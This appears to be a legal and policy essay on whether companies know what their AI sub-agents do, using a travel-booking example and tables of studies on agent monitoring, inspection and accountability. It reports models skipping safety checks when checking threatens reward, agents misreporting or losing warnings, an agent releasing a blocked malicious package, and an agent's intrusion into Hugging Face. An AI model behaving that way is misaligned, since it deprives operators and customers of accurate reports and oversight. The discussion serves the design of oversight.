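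Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then asked nine language models to judge the same cards. The results for four of them, converted from percentages into numbers of cards, were:

| Model | Untrustworthy cards found, out of 28 | Harmless cards wrongly flagged, out of 282 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 |

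The nine models caught between 26% and 92% of a separate set of 260 artificial cards, all of which contained attacks. Newer models may do better, but the travel agency's choice of model still determines how many warnings it will get. Every false alarm may lose the agency a booking or take up an employee's time, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a model that raises few alarms. That preference may well be sensible, but it becomes suspicious if the agency tested several models and picked one because that model missed the problems.

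### The operator and the model

What "the system" knew can refer to the operator or to the orchestrator. The operator is the company that runs the orchestrator, here the travel agency. It writes the orchestrator's instructions, decides what the logs record and assigns people to read them. The orchestrator is a model that processes text, and it can receive a warning that doesn't reach anyone at the company.

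Suppose the payment agent reports a successful identity check but says it couldn't confirm how long the checker keeps passport photos. The agency has instructed its orchestrator to return either a confirmed booking or an error. Because the payment went through, the orchestrator returns a confirmed booking, and the warning stays in a log.

The law can mostly avoid the philosophical question of whether a language model can believe, and so know, anything. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that neither an AI agent nor the sub-agents it creates can be sued, because they are not legal persons. The legal question is whether the information the model processed counts as known to the agency.

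If a human booking clerk had read the same message, American agency law would usually attribute the clerk's knowledge to the employer, as long as it was material to the clerk's duties. A model is not an agent in this legal sense. An agency relationship requires both sides to agree to it, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) argues that current AI agents cannot really do so. If courts attributed knowledge to a company only from its legal agents, the company could reduce what it legally knows by replacing its clerks with software.

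Treating the operator as knowing everything its orchestrator processes would go too far, because an orchestrator may process millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could act on. A fairer test, based on the imaginary employee in the German government's guidance, would be whether a competent clerk who read the message would have reported it. One vague remark about storage periods might not be worth reporting, but a clerk who handled 400 bookings with the same remark in a month would notice the pattern. An orchestrator that starts each booking with no memory of earlier ones would miss it. The operator chose that design, so it seems fair to expect the operator to have some other way of noticing patterns.

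### Do agents check the work they delegate?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in teams of AI agents, including missing or incomplete checks, checks that reach the wrong result, and agents that do not pass on information another agent needs. In one example, an agent learned that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't tell the agent supervising it, which kept trying to log in with the wrong details.

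This is good evidence that warnings can get lost between agents, but not that agents avoid information. The agent in the example gained nothing by not mentioning the username, and the omission made the shared task fail. The card experiment doesn't test avoidance either, because its designers told the models to look for problems. It measured how well models can spot bad cards, but an orchestrator with that ability may never examine a card unless its instructions require it.

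No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to separate deliberate avoidance of information by AI agents from carelessness. An experiment could do this by adapting the moral wiggle room game to give an orchestrator a free way to check a sub-agent's work. In one version, a bad result would force the orchestrator to abandon the task. In the other, it could switch to an equally good sub-agent without penalty. If the orchestrator checked less often when a bad result would end the task, carelessness alone could not explain the difference.

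The operator's avoidance probably matters more legally than the model's. A model that skips checks because its training rewarded finished bookings has no plan to escape liability. The agency's managers might have one if they noticed the skipped checks and left the training or instructions unchanged.

### Logs that nobody reads

No settled rule determines when an unread log counts as a company's knowledge. Under the German government's test for supply chains, a company is treated as knowing information that it controls and its staff could readily notice. If courts borrowed that test, the answers for the travel agency might be as follows.

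| Where the warning is | Does it count as the agency's knowledge? |
|---|---|
| On a screen of alerts that staff are supposed to check daily | Almost certainly, even if nobody looked that day |
| In a text log on the agency's own servers | Probably, if a competent employee would have searched for such warnings |
| On the payment company's servers, available on request | Probably not, until something gives the agency a reason to ask |
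| Nowhere, because nobody recorded it | Only if a properly organised agency would have recorded it |

The text log is the hardest case. The agency controls it as fully as it controls a letter in its post room, but staff can't readily notice one sentence among two million records. A few years ago, that would have been a good excuse for missing it. Today an employee can ask an AI tool to find every message that mentions the storage of passports, so the excuse holds only to the extent that the tool is slow or unreliable.

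### A formula for corporate knowledge

Perrier turns this idea into a formula. In this model, how well a company knows a fact depends on how quickly and reliably it could establish the fact using its own people and systems. Every available procedure, such as a search of the logs followed by a check, gets a score:

score = 1 / (1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε)

T is the time the procedure is expected to take, and τ is a reference time that reflects what is reasonable in the circumstances. The chance that the procedure gives a wrong answer is ε. It combines the error rates of searching (a), summarising (b) and checking (c), on the assumption that the errors are independent:

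ε = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

The company's score for a fact is the score of its best procedure. Actual knowledge requires that the company ran a procedure scoring above a set threshold, while constructive knowledge requires only that such a procedure was available. To show willful blindness, one would look for a check so easy and reliable that its score is close to 1, and for evidence that the company was aware the fact was highly probable and deliberately skipped the check. Perrier gives the example of a financial firm whose regulator warns it about payment patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. Searching for these patterns would take seconds, but a senior manager tells staff to run no new searches until the next scheduled audit.

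Suppose the travel agency can search its logs for signs that a sub-agent keeps passport photos. The search takes two minutes. It misses the relevant records 4% of the time, the AI tool misstates them 2% of the time, and the final check is wrong 3% of the time. The total chance of error is 1 − 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 8.7%. With a reference time of one hour, the score is

1 / (1 + 2/60) × 0.913 ≈ 0.88

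Reading the logs by hand would take 40 hours and score only about 0.02, even with a 5% error rate. The agency's score is therefore 0.88. Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in a simulation, and by that standard the agency has constructive knowledge even if nobody ran the search.

Suppose that several customers have reported identity theft. An engineer tells a manager that the identity checker is probably responsible, and the manager forbids anyone to search the logs before the annual audit. This would probably be willful blindness under Perrier's test, although the test doesn't specify how close to 1 the score must be. The engineer's warning wouldn't change the score, which would still be 0.88. The score shows that finding out would have been easy, which helps rebut a claim that the search was impractical. Proving the manager's belief and deliberate choice would require other evidence, such as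 emails and witnesses.

The result also depends heavily on the reference time. Perrier's simulation compares two invented companies searching 62 documents, and its scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds. At that value, the travel agency's two-minute search would score only 0.07. One of the simulated companies found the right documents in 5.9 seconds, without error, but scored only 0.63, so the formula counts it as not knowing something it had just looked up correctly. Perrier calls this a toy model, and a court could choose a longer reference time, but then much of the legal argument would be about that choice.

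A worse problem for a law meant to make companies look is that a company can lower its score by making itself worse at finding things out. If the travel agency keeps no logs, no search can find the warning and the agency's score falls to zero. A bad search tool has the same effect. In the simulation, the company with the old keyword search scored zero whenever the incriminating documents used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing.

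Perrier has two answers to this. A court could treat reliance on a feeble search as evidence of willful blindness when a better one was readily available. It could also look at the share of legally important facts that a company can establish, weighted by importance. Suppose the agency should be able to find out whether sub-agents keep passport photos (weight 5), whether charges match bookings (weight 3) and whether fares are correct (weight 2). If it can establish only the last two, its share is 5 out of 10. Perrier would treat a persistently low share as a sign of negligence. This solves much of the problem, but it turns the formula into a version of the broadest should-have-known rule, and someone still has to decide which facts a company ought to be able to find.

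### Choosing and supervising agents

Under American negligence law, someone who hires without reasonable care can be liable for negligent selection if the person hired harms a third party, and someone who fails to monitor that person can be liable for negligent supervision. Gabison and Xian apply both to AI agents. The travel agency may be liable for negligent selection when it picks the orchestrator, but Gabison and Xian think the orchestrator's choice of other agents is more likely to fall under negligent supervision.

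Both generally depend on what the agency knew or should have known, so ignorance is a defence only if it was reasonable. How much supervision is reasonable varies with the risk. Gabison and Xian use holiday bookings as an example of a task that needs less supervision than designing a public library and ordering its materials. That seems right for the choice of hotel but less convincing for the passport, which the customer cannot easily replace and a thief can use for years.

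A company can also be vicariously liable for its agents' wrongdoing, even if it wasn't at fault and didn't know about it. This liability normally doesn't extend to independent contractors. To decide whether someone is an independent contractor, courts look at the contract and at how much control the company exercised. A travel agency that inspects its sub-agents and directs their work could therefore face a greater risk of liability than one that does neither. American trafficking law gives buyers a similar reason to avoid close involvement with their suppliers.

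The contract may not settle the matter either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that A2A standardises the exchange between agents but does not cover the legal relationship between their companies. The agency might have negotiated terms with the payment company but would have none with the identity checker.

Mukherjee and Chang are more pessimistic about existing law. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several sub-agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. They argue that such a general request is no evidence that the user knew about the copying or was willfully blind to it, and that the user may have been unable to supervise the sub-agents. They propose that courts examine how the system itself works, including its goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards, as evidence that the people behind it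 were at fault.

Their argument is strongest for the customer who typed "book me a trip to Lisbon" and weaker for the travel agency, which wrote the instructions, chose the log settings and could have limited which agents the orchestrator may use. These choices leave records, and a court can ask whether the choices were reasonable without first establishing what anyone knew about a particular sub-agent.

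Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that ordinary monitoring will work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions and act at great speed and scale. Courts might respond by no longer asking what the agency knew. Gabison and Xian suggest that when a system is too opaque, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself. The agency would then gain nothing from its ignorance, but careful supervision would help it only if it could prove that care.

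### The AI Act's "reason to consider"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a duty triggered by knowledge for deployers, the companies that use high-risk AI systems. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

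"Reason to consider" is a better trigger than actual knowledge, because a deployer can have a reason without having drawn the conclusion. The monitoring duty also makes it harder for the deployer to avoid having such a reason. Together, this trigger and the monitoring duty are closer to the CSDDD than to the German rule for indirect suppliers.

Most of the travel example would fall outside the article, however. Booking trips is not on the act's list of high-risk uses, and the list excludes systems that only confirm people's identities. Suppose the payment company lets customers pay in instalments and delegates the credit check to another agent. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. But a deployer is someone who uses a system under its own authority, which fits the payment company much better than the travel agency. The agency could therefore receive a high-risk system's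 results several times a minute and have no duties under Article 26(5).

A deployer can still limit what it learns about problems. The act requires it to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. A payment company that leaves the logs with the credit-checking company therefore keeps fewer records that might give it a reason to act. Having a reason to act is also a heavy burden, since the company must then stop using the system. As with the boot manufacturer, that makes ignorance more attractive unless the penalty is also heavy. The maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, which should be enough if authorities check for breaches.

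### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects regardless of fault, so a victim doesn't have to prove what the manufacturer knew. If the travel agency developed its own orchestrator, it could count as a manufacturer, and it might also be liable for defects in another company's agent that it had integrated as a component.

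Knowledge still matters in one defence. In most cases, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so it doesn't matter that the manufacturer had never read the relevant research. An agency could not excuse a well-known weakness in agent cards by saying that its engineers had not heard of it.

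The rules on evidence reduce the advantage of keeping quiet. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer that never kept logs has none to disclose, so this presumption probably doesn't apply to it. But the court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the causal link is at least likely. Missing logs may make it easier for the victim to show that proof is excessively difficult.

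An agency's incentive to keep logs therefore depends on what they would contain. It can use records of careful checks to rebut a presumption, but if it expects the logs to contain ignored warnings, it may prefer to keep none. Arlen described the same conflict for companies that monitor their employees.

The directive would do little for the Lisbon customer in any case. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It does not cover money lost to an identity thief or the sale of a passport photo. The customer would have to rely on data protection law or ordinary negligence, where what the agency should have known about the identity checker may matter again.

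## How a duty to inspect sub-agents could be designed

Existing law mostly holds the travel agency to a standard of reasonable supervision of its agents, which doesn't specify what the agency should check. A more specific duty could take at least five forms, which are easiest to compare using the same trip to Lisbon, with its payment agent and unknown identity checker.

| Rule | What the agency must do | Closest supply chain rule | Main cost |
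|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reports | Act when somebody reports a fault | The German act's trigger for indirect suppliers | Almost nothing until a report arrives |
| Log review | Keep logs and act on whatever a competent reviewer would notice in them | The German government's broad reading of that trigger | Storing and reading the logs |
| Risk assessment | Rate each task before delegating it and inspect risky work closely | The amended CSDDD, which starts with scoping | Rating every task and inspecting some thoroughly |
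| Random inspection | Inspect a random sample of finished tasks | None exactly, though BAFA's checks without a specific cause come close | Rises with the size of the sample |
| Verification gate | Take no consequential action on a result that nobody has verified | The EU deforestation regulation | A check and a delay every time |

### Waiting for a fault report

If the agency only has to act on reported faults, it can stay ignorant by making reports unlikely. For example, it could choose sub-agents that return only a result or an error. It may not even need to do this, because AI agents often fail to report problems.

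*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested four models on questions such as the release years of five books. On facts newer than the models' training data, a single agent that searched the web itself got 75% right on average, while an orchestrator that had to send every question to a sub-agent got 66%. In one run, the orchestrator told a sub-agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The sub-agent didn't report the block, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed the same way. Instructing sub-agents to report such failures helped only a little.

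Agents don't seem to check each other's claims either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, and found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. The tagging was partly automated and may have missed some cases, but such checks are clearly rare.

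Once sent, a warning still has to reach a person who can act on it. In the Lisbon booking, it must pass from the identity checker to the payment agent, then to the orchestrator, and then to an employee. If each handover succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the employee receives 0.8³, or about 51%, of the warnings. For the employee to receive 90%, each handover would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time. But the losses may overlap, for example if the same vague wording causes them at every step, and the employee could then receive as many as 80% of the warnings.

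It could also be much lower. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one agent find a reason to stop, such as a missing approval, and varied the note that told the next agent about it. The finding survived every time the note carried it over directly, but 97.2% of findings lost their force when the note had gone through several simulated rounds of compression. Some notes still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality. These handovers were designed to put pressure on the warning, so everyday losses are probably smaller. Only about a third of the compressed notes led to a forbidden action.

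This problem is fairly easy to fix. In one of the tests, the last agent took a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding an explicit stop label to the note cut this to zero, but adding only the unmet condition left it at 73.4%. A rule based on fault reports should therefore require every agent in the chain to pass on a warning unchanged, with a clear instruction to stop. This would keep warnings from getting lost on the way up, but it wouldn't help when nobody sends one.

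### Logs that a competent reviewer would read

Under a log rule, the agency would be treated as knowing what a competent reviewer of the logs would have noticed. It would also have a duty to keep logs, so it could not avoid the rule by having none. Logs can also settle disputes about honesty. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, some agents reported that a document had not been provided when another agent, which they had never contacted, had it. Without records of what had happened on each machine, nobody could tell whether these reports were mistakes or lies.

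But a log records only the information sent to it. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, the orchestrator received the sub-agents' final answers and nothing about how they had worked, which keeps its input short and reduces the compute needed to process it. A travel agency with the same design could store every message for ten years and still have no record of what happened to the passport photo. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general problem that an error can spread from one organisation's agents to another's without either organisation seeing its whole path.

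The rule would therefore have to specify what the log must contain. For each delegated task, the agency might have to record who did the work, whom they passed it to, what personal data went with it, and what anyone checked. A sub-agent that refused to supply this would leave a visible gap in the log. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) suggests a more definite job for the reviewer, testing whether the recorded evidence supports each claim. It points out that a small factual error can make the whole system fail once later agents treat it as authoritative.

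Reading logs can be cheap. Suppose an AI tool can read the log of one booking for two cents, while a thorough inspection, including questions to the sub-agents' companies, costs €5. Reading the logs of 1,000 bookings then costs €20. But an AI reviewer may notice a problem and do nothing about it. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a shopping agent saw that a warehouse list contradicted a merchant's claim to be out of stock, and abandoned the purchase anyway. The legal standard would still work well in such a case, because the agency would count as knowing about the contradiction whatever its software did next.

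### Choosing what to inspect

Inspecting all 1,000 bookings thoroughly would cost €5,000. A risk-based rule saves money by concentrating inspection on the tasks where a failure would matter most. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which sets out a framework for delegation between agents, lists properties that could identify these tasks, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, whether its effects can be undone, and how much sensitive information the task needs. A hotel search is low-risk by nearly all of these measures, but a passport check is high-risk because nobody can take back a copied photo.

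Suppose 20 of the 1,000 tasks fail. If the agency rates 100 tasks as risky and these include ten of the failures, inspecting them costs €500, or €50 per failure found. If its ratings are no better than chance, the same €500 of inspections finds two failures, or €250 per failure found.

Because the agency controls the ratings, it can use them to stay ignorant. It could rate the whole payment as routine because the payment company is well known, and never consider where the passport goes. It could also divide a risky job until no part looks risky. Tomašev and colleagues describe criminals hiding a harmful plan this way, and a company could do the same to avoid inspections. Treating unknown sub-agents as high risk would help, as would treating leather of unknown origin as risky under the CSDDD.

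A random sample is harder to manipulate, provided that someone draws it after the work is done. Suppose each of the 1,000 tasks has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others, and each has a 5% chance of an inspection that always reveals a failure. The chance that a particular task both fails and gets inspected is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. The chance of catching at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

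| Share inspected | Cost | Chance of catching at least one failure | Failures caught on average, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €250 | 63% | 1 |
| 10% | €500 | 86% | 2 |
| 15% | €750 | 95% | 3 |

The last two columns show that a random sample is good at revealing that a sub-agent has a problem but bad at protecting individual customers. Even a 15% sample lets about 17 failed tasks through. Random sampling also works poorly for rare disasters. If only one task in 1,000 fails, a 5% sample has about a 5% chance of catching a failure.

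Sampling can still work when failures are not independent. Suppose the sub-agent works perfectly for nine weeks and then fails 20% of its tasks in the tenth, so that its average is still 2%. With 1,000 tasks a week, a 5% sample finds nothing for nine weeks and is almost certain to find a failure in the tenth, when the agency needs to know. Assuming that inspections catch every failure is more generous. If an inspection spots only 60% of failures, the 63% falls to 45%. If the identity checker sells passport photos without leaving a trace in any booking, inspecting every booking would not reveal it.

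An operator could satisfy a sampling rule with cursory inspections, like the companies that send all their suppliers the same questionnaire. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) partly addresses this with a formal model of spot checks, in which an inspector audits a task with a set probability and tests a random selection of the agent's claims. If the inspector audits 20% of tasks and tests three of ten kinds of claim each time, a given kind of false claim has a 6% chance of being tested. An audit that tests nothing counts as inconclusive, and the inspector then rejects the result, so the operator gains nothing from an empty inspection.

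The sample also has to be unpredictable, because a sub-agent that could tell which passport checks the agency would inspect might do only those properly. The two methods work well together, since a random sample of the tasks rated low risk would show whether the agency had rated them honestly.

### Stopping unverified results

A verification gate would let the orchestrator search and compare freely, but would stop it from charging a card or sending a passport based on an unverified result. An agency that didn't know whether a result was correct would then lose the booking, much as an importer without the required coordinates loses its sale under the deforestation regulation.

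This rule has the best experimental support of the five. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw verification only where the system enforced it, for example through an automatic comparison that rejected a result because its numbers differed too much. Sun and colleagues found that a check just before the action can work even after the warning has been lost. When the handover notes were damaged, the last agent took a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. With the same notes, instructing the agent to check for authorisation first reduced this to 1.6%, and a simulated permission lookup reduced it to zero.

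Building the gate into software that can block the action would be safer than relying on the model to stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one that they should complete and one that they should decline. The models were right 21 percentage points more often on the tasks they should complete. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a security agent marked a malicious software package as blocked, but another agent released it anyway.

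An operator can get around a gate by defining "consequential" narrowly or "verified" loosely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that automatic checks are most reliable where there are structured records, such as database fields and transaction receipts, and that an agent can pick evidence that makes a wrong action look right. Software can easily confirm that the amount charged matches the price of the trip, but not that the identity checker has deleted a photo. If the law demanded proof of deletion, the agency couldn't make any booking that needed a passport check. If the law accepted an auditor's certificate instead, some operators would look for the most lenient auditor.

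Tomašev and colleagues expect competition on price and speed to push agents towards skipping expensive checks, so they want verification to be mandatory for some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data. Those seem like the right tasks to gate. A reasonable duty for the travel agency might put gates on payments and passport transfers, require random inspections of everything else, and require the agency to keep logs good enough for both.

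### The orchestrator's own reasons not to look

These rules apply to the operator, but the orchestrator often decides whether to check a result. Suppose the agency trains the orchestrator with a scoring system that gives it one point for each booking, deducts half a point for the delay when it discovers a fault and has to find another sub-agent, and deducts nothing for a fault it misses. A check takes time worth 0.01 points, and 2% of results are faulty. The orchestrator then loses an average of 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.02 points, on each check and never gains any. Even if checks took no time, it would still lose an average of 0.01 points on each one. This gives it the same incentive to avoid checking that the boot manufacturer had.

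To make checking worthwhile, the expected penalty for a missed fault would have to exceed one point. If only one missed fault in ten is ever found, the penalty has to be more than ten points. If the agency also stops deducting points for delays that follow a discovery, five points are enough.

The claim that an orchestrator trained this way would learn not to check is an inference. The nearest evidence is from *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), which tested models that had not been trained on such a score. The models had to decide whether to launch a system, such as one for healthcare or fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. The models could look at safety evidence before deciding, and the table shows how often they did in one set of 50 scenarios.

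| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking is free | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking is free but brings a duty to fix problems, with possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Looking costs 60 points | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

When Tafveez kept the duty to fix problems but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 looked 86% of the time and Sonnet 96%, so the threat to the reward deterred them more than the duty did. Carelessness can't easily explain o3's result, since it always looked when looking lost it no points and had no consequences. This resembles the moral wiggle room game, but only one of the four models reacted strongly. A stated duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus look more often when looking meant losing 60 points, perhaps because it made the inspection seem like normal procedure. This result is encouraging for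 anyone who wants to write such a duty into an orchestrator's instructions.

Tafveez chose the 50 scenarios partly because models had been easy to sway in them, so the percentages don't describe models in general. Newer models may also behave differently. Across the main benchmark, the models responded far more to how severe a problem might be than to how likely it was. Raising the stated likelihood from 10% to 70% increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points. An orchestrator that rates the risk of its own tasks might also give too little weight to likelihood.

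The models' explanations were a poor guide to their behavior. None of their explanations for skipping the evidence was classified as deliberate ignorance. But in selected cases, presenting the evidence differently changed between 48% and 80% of decisions, and the models often didn't mention the change. An inspector who reads an orchestrator's stated reasons would probably not learn that it avoids bad news.

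Operators can change the costs instead. Removing the cost of looking made a model look in at least 91% of the cases where it had skipped the evidence, which suggests paying for checks from a separate budget. Encouraging words may do less. In 240 trials with two models, Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, while allocating more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. This is only indirect support, because Su measured how well the models did their own tasks, not whether they checked anyone else's.

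### Where the supply chain comparison fails

The main reason to wait until somebody reports a problem is that looking for one is expensive and slow. The boot manufacturer's search cost €50,000, took months and might have involved a flight to South Asia. For many checks on AI agents, that reason has nearly disappeared, because the travel agency can have software read 1,000 logs in a morning. It still applies when the answer isn't in the agents' output. For example, finding out what the identity checker does with old photos may require a contract, an auditor and a visit to its offices.

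Replacing a sub-agent is also easier than replacing a tannery. Children at a tannery may end up worse off when a buyer leaves, but software isn't harmed when an orchestrator switches to another identity checker, so the law needs fewer safeguards against hasty exits. A small company could still lose its customers because of a false alarm, and Tomašev and colleagues want contracts between agents to compensate the one doing the work if a task is cancelled.

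Copying makes inspection both more and less useful. If 500 copies of an agent run the same software, the agency can learn something about all of them from one careful inspection. But the copies also share any flaw, and an update can make the inspection worthless within a day. A bad agent can also return under another name or, unlike a physical site such as a tannery, vanish. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI system improve his internet connection and later learns from the FBI that it has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved had been shut down months earlier.

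An AI inspector may well share the blind spots of the sub-agent it inspects, whereas a human auditor in a tannery is unlikely to share the owner's blind spots about child labour. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Buying the inspector from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge and found that both were wrong in the same places.

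Suppose two inspectors each miss 20% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of failures get past both. If half of each inspector's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 11% do. If all their misses coincide, the second inspector adds nothing. The agency might not notice, because a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

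Some checks should therefore not depend on a model's judgement. One is to compare the charge with the receipt. Another might be to send the identity checker a few test passports with invented names, with the payment company's agreement, and see whether those names turn up elsewhere.

### Secrets, privacy, delay and tired reviewers

The payment company may object that its choice of identity checker is a trade secret, as the leather dealer might about its tanneries. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent should check the agents it hires and pass a signed report up the chain. The travel agency would then verify the payment company's work and its method of checking others, perhaps with a certificate from a third party. This protects the secret, but the agency has to trust the company that has the most to lose from reporting a problem. Tomašev and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge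 proofs, which use cryptography to show that a company ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that a passport check took place, but not that nobody kept another copy of the photo.

Privacy is a more serious objection to the log rule. An agency that stored every message in full would accumulate passport photos that thieves could also steal. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often sent one another entire private files when a single fact would have been enough, so more questions between agents could lead to more leaks. The log should record that a passport went to a named company at a certain time, without storing a copy of the passport.

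Delay matters most for the gate. A customer may accept a three-second payment check but not a day's wait for an auditor. The agency can reduce delays by checking reversible steps afterwards, for instance by holding a hotel room it can still cancel. The passport needs a check beforehand, but most of that work concerns the company rather than the individual booking, so the agency could do it once and repeat it from time to time. Tomašev and colleagues worry that thorough verification could become a luxury that poorer users go without, and want a minimum level of verification for everyone.

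Human reviewers can handle only so many alerts. Suppose an AI inspector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good results. If 20 of 1,000 tasks fail, it will raise 116 alarms, 98 of them false. After a week of this, a reviewer may start approving everything. Inspecting a random 5% of the tasks would produce only about six alarms, which a reviewer could read carefully. *Clarus* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating research agents, notes that audits add cost, delay and false judgements. The system varies the intensity of its audits with the risk.

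Overload can also serve as an excuse. An agency could appoint one employee to review 10,000 alerts a day and blame that person when something goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain of agents mainly to absorb liability. Under the log rule, the agency would be judged by what a properly staffed review would have found.

### Tracing an agent to someone responsible

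Inspection duties are hard to enforce if nobody can tell whose agent caused the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out. Suppose an agent is running a scam with stolen passports. The police, or another authorised body, put a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference number, into a message the agent will read. If the agent uses a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the string ends up in that company's logs. The company then searches a short period of its logs for the string and finds the account. If criminals rewrite incoming messages to remove such strings, the authority can instead use details the agent needs for the scam, so that removing them would also spoil the scam.

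Their example of the gap is an OpenAI agent's 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations were connected.

The method doesn't cover agents whose owners run the language model on their own computers, and it depends on an honest model provider that keeps logs. It can also be used only after somebody has noticed harm. For the travel agency, it would work like a better complaints channel. It would involve no inspection, but it would make ignorance less profitable by raising the chance that a missed fault is traced to the company responsible.

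Other proposals would identify agents in advance. Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which links an AI system's actions to a human, from thick identity, which tells AI agents apart as lasting actors with goals of their own. To establish both, they propose the "A-corp", a company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. It could own property and be sued, and its legal acts would be valid only if they carried its digital certificate. The agents running it would have a reason to supervise their sub-agents, because a lawsuit could take away money and computing power they needed.

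This last step assumes that AI agents respond to such losses roughly as companies do, which is much less certain than the value of a certificate. An A-corp with few assets would also have little to lose. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough. They observe that people who use AI agents will generally prefer those agents to be hard to trace because this makes the users harder to sue, and a boot manufacturer has a similar reason to keep its suppliers secret.

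*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent public registry that ties every AI agent to an identified legal person. Software would check each action against legal terms attached to the agent, and the person responsible could withdraw its authority. Organisations would admit only registered agents, so the payment company could not pass a passport to an anonymous one. Separately from the registry, the paper argues that because so many incidents of agents exceeding their instructions are now public, a company using agents ought to know about this kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted the particular incident. If courts agree, the travel agency will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The paper leaves open how to deal with agents outside the system and how well the design would work in practice.

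A registry that showed everyone behind each agent would reveal much about people's private lives. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses a national identity layer in China that would keep an agent's owner hidden until a legal proceeding combined separately held pieces of information. It concedes that the person identified may be a straw man, a real person who is registered as the owner but isn't the one responsible. The passport seller in the Lisbon case could probably pay someone a modest fee to lend a name.
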